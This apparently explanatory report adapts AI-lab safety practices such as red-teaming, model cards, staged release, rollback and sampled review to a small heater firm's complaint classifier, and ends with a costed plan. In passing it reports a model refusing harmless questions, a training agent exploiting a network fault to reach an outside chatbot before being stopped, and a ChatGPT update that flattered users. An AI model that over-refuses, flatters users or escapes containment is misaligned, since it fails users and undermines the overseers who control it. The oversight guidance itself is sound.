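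Kelly and colleagues' failure rates are probably higher than a firm would see on ordinary questions, because they kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. Their questions also leaned towards images, which caused 73% of the wrong answers. For one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reducing the amount of reasoning before each answer lowered scores by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones, so a firm that sorts photographs of faulty parts may gain little from paying for more reasoning when the model misreads a photograph.

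The researchers also counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score on the stricter measure by 4.4 points. A message about burning or electric shocks might well trigger a refusal too. The software around the heater firm's model should therefore treat any answer other than a clear "not urgent", including an empty one, as urgent.

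Writing good tests is harder than it looks. The researchers discarded 115 of 251 families that had passed a check with human volunteers, mostly because a question was ambiguous, a variant had changed the task or the reference answer was wrong. A colleague who hasn't seen the answers should work through the heater firm's variants before the firm tests the model on them.

### Red-teaming by colleagues

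Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The armed forces and computer security firms did it long before AI labs. OpenAI says in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their own safety work, that it red-teams its models before release and that outside collaborators also take part in its evaluations.

The heater firm cannot hire outside experts to attack its model, but it can ask four colleagues to try for two hours. If the model is a classifier, they try to write complaints that describe a danger but that the model will miss. The people who answer the phone are well suited to this because they know that a customer with a smouldering socket may begin by apologising for the trouble. If the model is a chatbot, they try to get it to give instructions for disabling a safety switch. The developer should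 take notes rather than take part, since people tend to test for what they already thought of when they built something.

The result is a list of faults, and the firm should not turn it into a percentage. If colleagues find 12 complaints that the model misses, the firm has 12 things to fix but can't estimate recall from them, because the colleagues stopped after two hours and chose the hardest cases they could imagine.

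Of the cases above, the Korean chatbot Luda is the best argument for red-teaming, because many users set out to provoke it. A few colleagues trying to do the same would probably have found some of its offensive replies. That is a guess about one case, and a lab's red team has more skill and time than a small firm's employees testing for an afternoon.

An AI agent can write hundreds of extra attacks for little money, but the firm should have its own staff write the first ones, because the complaints an agent invents may all sound alike and be unlike what customers write.

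### Model cards

A model card is a short document stating what a model is for, what it was trained on and how it was tested. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, decades after makers of electronic components began publishing data sheets. The labs' system cards are much longer versions.

The heater firm's model card needs only one page. It might record that the model sorts English emails sent to customer service, that nobody has tested it on chat messages, that it found 174 of 200 urgent complaints in March with a cut-off of 0.02, and which folder holds the previous version. Whoever takes over when the builder leaves will need most of this in the first week.

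OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a system. Aviation and nuclear power used them first. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration and concedes that AI models are hard to assess with the same rigour. A small firm can borrow the idea by adding two sentences to its card, one saying why it believes the model is safe to use and one describing an observation that would change its mind. For the heater firm, the second might be "more than 30 missed complaints in any month".

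A card can also mislead if nobody updates it. The easiest protection is a rule that no new version of a model goes into use until its card has a new date and new results.

### Staged release, rollback and post-mortems

Large software companies were releasing updates to a small share of users first, and keeping the old version ready to restore, well before labs did so with AI models. OpenAI's three stages add a formal review before each step. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, because a safeguard may be less effective in the next stage. For example, when OpenAI moves a model from isolated research to internal use, the model gains access to the company's chat system and source code, so isolation no longer works as a safeguard.

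The heater firm can do the same by having three people meet for an hour before each step. Before the model begins to reorder the queue as well as mark messages, they have to decide what will replace the safeguard of staff reading everything in order of arrival.

Stages depend on scale more than most practices do, because rare faults take many cases to appear. If a firm sees no failures in n cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Suppose the heater firm lets a language model answer customers and finds no dangerous advice in the first 300 replies. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 dangerous replies in 10,000. A lab with millions of users collects 300 replies almost at once, but a small firm may need weeks. It should therefore set the length of a stage by the number of cases checked rather than by time.

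Rollback means going back to the previous version, or to no model at all. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. An incident there in September 2026 suggests that giving the order can take longer. An agent in training used a fault in the network set-up to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

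At a small firm, the delay is more likely to come from uncertainty about who may decide than from the software. The heater firm could name two people who can switch the model off without asking anyone, and write down how to do it. It should also test this once, on a quiet day, to check that messages return to order of arrival. The firm needs to store the old model together with its cut-off and data preparation code, because nobody has tested the old model with a new cut-off.

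A post-mortem records what happened in a failure, why it happened and what will change. Air accident investigators made the practice routine, and software companies adopted it with the rule that the report should not blame individuals. OpenAI's explanation of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users is a public example. Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements.

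A small firm rarely needs to publish anything, unless customers were at risk or the law requires it to tell them. A one-page note for colleagues takes about three hours to write. It is most useful if it also covers near misses, such as an urgent complaint that a colleague happened to spot in the wrong pile.

### Sampled human review and a named owner

OpenAI can monitor all the output of its frontier models in research and internal use only because software does most of the reading. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used during development. A small classifier costs almost nothing to run, but staff time is scarce, so the sensible substitute is for staff to read a sample of its output, much as factories have checked samples from each batch for about a century.

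A purely random sample wastes much of that time, because missed complaints are rare among the heater firm's unflagged messages. Suppose half of the 40 complaints missed each month are among the 500 unflagged messages with the highest scores. If the firm reads 100 of those 500, it should find about four. It can draw the other 100 at random from the lower-scoring ones, because some of the worst errors are complaints that the model scored near zero. Reading all 200 messages takes 50 minutes a month.

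The firm can scale up the count from each part separately. If it finds four misses in a fifth of the high-scoring group, it can estimate about 20 in the whole group. The estimate is rough, but if it doubles and stays at that level for several months, the firm has reason to investigate.

Somebody has to do this every month, so the last practice is to name a safety owner. Anthropic found that dedicated teams should run the testing tools, while the people closest to the product write most of the tests. It adds that a set of tests needs a clear owner to stay useful. In a 30-person company, the owner could be the customer service manager, who knows what an urgent complaint looks like and doesn't need to know how the model works.

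The owner and the builder should be different people. American bank regulators applied the same principle in 2011 when they told banks to have models checked by staff who had not developed them. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for compliance, but lets micro and small manufacturers rely on an outsider who is permanently available to them. A firm in which one person does everything could similarly rely on its accountant's IT adviser or another local company.

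A job title achieves little by itself, as the allegations about Earnest's compliance officer suggest. The heater firm's owner needs a date in the calendar and the authority to switch the model off.

### What does not carry over

Capability thresholds measure what a model could do in the wrong hands. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A classifier that answers "urgent" or "not urgent" has no such abilities to measure. A firm that fine-tunes an open chat model might have more reason to worry, but it lacks the experts to test for these abilities and has to rely on the original developer's results.

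The labs' governance documents also have a narrow scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by a Californian law on frontier AI or by the EU's rules on systemic risk, and a small firm's models fall far outside both categories. The practice of deciding in advance what action a given result will lead to does carry over from thresholds, and release criteria already include it.

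Interpretability monitors read a model's internal activity for signs of unwanted behaviour. Building one takes specialists and access to the model's internals, and a firm renting a service lacks that access. The probes that Cao and colleagues built became less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. The heater firm has easier options. If it uses a simple word-based model, it can list the words and phrases with the most weight and see that "engineer sent" is among them.

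Containment protects against a model that acts on its own. After the July break-in, OpenAI put three layers of separation around its research models, and its strongest models now test the barriers continually. A model that only scores messages cannot act, so it does not need containment. But if a small firm gives an agent access to company email or files, it should grant only the permissions the task needs. This takes an hour and does not require a specialist, and IT departments have given staff the same advice for decades.

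### When the stakes are low

An owner might reasonably object that all this costs more than it saves. Anthropic partly agrees, noting that teams get surprisingly far at first with manual tests and intuition, and that systematic testing can look like overhead until a product has real users.

A check pays for itself if it prevents a loss larger than its cost. Together, the practices in the table take an estimated 11.5 person-days in the first year, or €2,875 at an estimated €250 a day. Suppose a shop loses €4,000 a year because its sales forecasts are poor. To pay for themselves, the checks would have to prevent almost three-quarters of that loss, which is unlikely, so the objection holds for this shop. Bianchini and colleagues' survey suggests that forecasts like these are the most common customised AI in small firms, so the objection holds for many of them. The shop needs little more than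 a spreadsheet with the forecast, actual sales and last year's sales for the same month.

For the heater firm, by contrast, one missed complaint might lead to a fire and a claim of €50,000. If so, the checks are worth their cost once they lower the yearly chance of such a claim by about six percentage points. No study has measured how many failures these practices prevent, so the owner has to guess whether they would lower it that much, and should probably guess cautiously.

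The calculation also includes only the firm's losses. A company that uses a model to sort job applications may save money every year while rejecting good candidates who never learn why. For decisions like these, low stakes for the firm are a poor reason to skip a test.

The owner could also do without the model and have people read every message as it arrives, which takes about 42 hours a month, or more than 60 working days a year. The checks take far less time, but people would probably miss fewer complaints than the model. A firm with 500 messages a month would do better to read them all, which takes about two hours.

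### EU rules and official templates

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or classify emergency calls. The heater firm's inbox probably doesn't count as high-risk, because messages to a repair company are not emergency calls. A system that scored loan applicants in the EU would count, even if the lender were small.

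For small and medium-sized companies with a high-risk system, the Act offers several kinds of relief:

- They may provide simplified technical documentation, and the Act instructs the European Commission to create a form for it.
- They have priority access, normally free of charge, to regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can test a system under an authority's supervision.
- Fees for official assessments must take their size into account.
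- Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, may run a simpler quality management system.

Small and medium-sized companies also face lower limits on fines. For most breaches, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000.

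In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, and extending much of the relief to companies with up to about 750 staff. Firms with a high-risk system should check the dates and size limits now in force. Some other duties apply to firms of any size, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a machine.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a small firm responsible for the whole model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power it took to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand emails uses a tiny fraction of that.

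A firm outside the high-risk category can use official documents as free templates. The Act's fourth annex lists what technical documentation must contain, including the system's purpose, data, measured accuracy and monitoring plan, and most of these headings fit on a model card. The UK government has a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithms, and Britain's data protection regulator offers a spreadsheet for assessing risks to personal data. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that OpenAI cites in its governance framework, takes much more work to adopt. Certification would be excessive for the heater firm unless a big customer insisted on it.

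### A costed plan for the heater firm

The plan below assumes that the firm already has a trained classifier and handles 10,000 messages a month. All hours are the author's estimates and exclude building the model and fixing the faults the checks find.

| When | Task | Who | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Write the release criteria and name an owner and a deputy | Owner and manager | 4 |
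| Week 1 | Collect 30 late or missed complaints and 20 harmless look-alikes, and have two people label them | Customer service | 8 |
| Week 2 | Write 75 variants of 25 urgent complaints | Customer service | 4 |
| Week 2 | Hold a two-hour red-teaming session for four people and write up the faults | Mixed group | 10 |
| Week 3 | Fill in the model card | Builder | 4 |
| Week 3 | Store the old version and practise switching the model off | Builder and owner | 4 |
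| Month 2 | Record a judgement on every message before seeing the model's mark | Customer service | 14 |
| Before each of two release steps | Hold a one-hour review | Three people | 6 |
| Every month after that | Read 200 unflagged messages, log customers' corrections and check the number of flags | Owner | 24 a year |
| Twice a year | Retrain, rerun the tests and update the card | Builder | 8 |
| After a serious miss, perhaps twice a year | Write a one-page note | Owner | 6 |

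The total is 92 hours, or 11.5 eight-hour days. The estimate for the trial month, the largest one-off item, assumes that staff would read every message anyway and need five extra seconds to record whether it is urgent. If they need 15 seconds, the trial month takes 42 hours and the total rises to 15 days.

If the model finds fewer than 170 of the 200 urgent complaints in the trial month, the firm does not release it. The firm can lower the cut-off or add training examples, but must then test the new version on messages from another month, which takes another 14 hours.

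A firm that can spare only three days should keep the release criteria, the switch-off exercise and the trial month, which together take 22 hours. The next practice to add is the red-teaming session if the model writes text that customers read, or the monthly sample if it only sorts messages.
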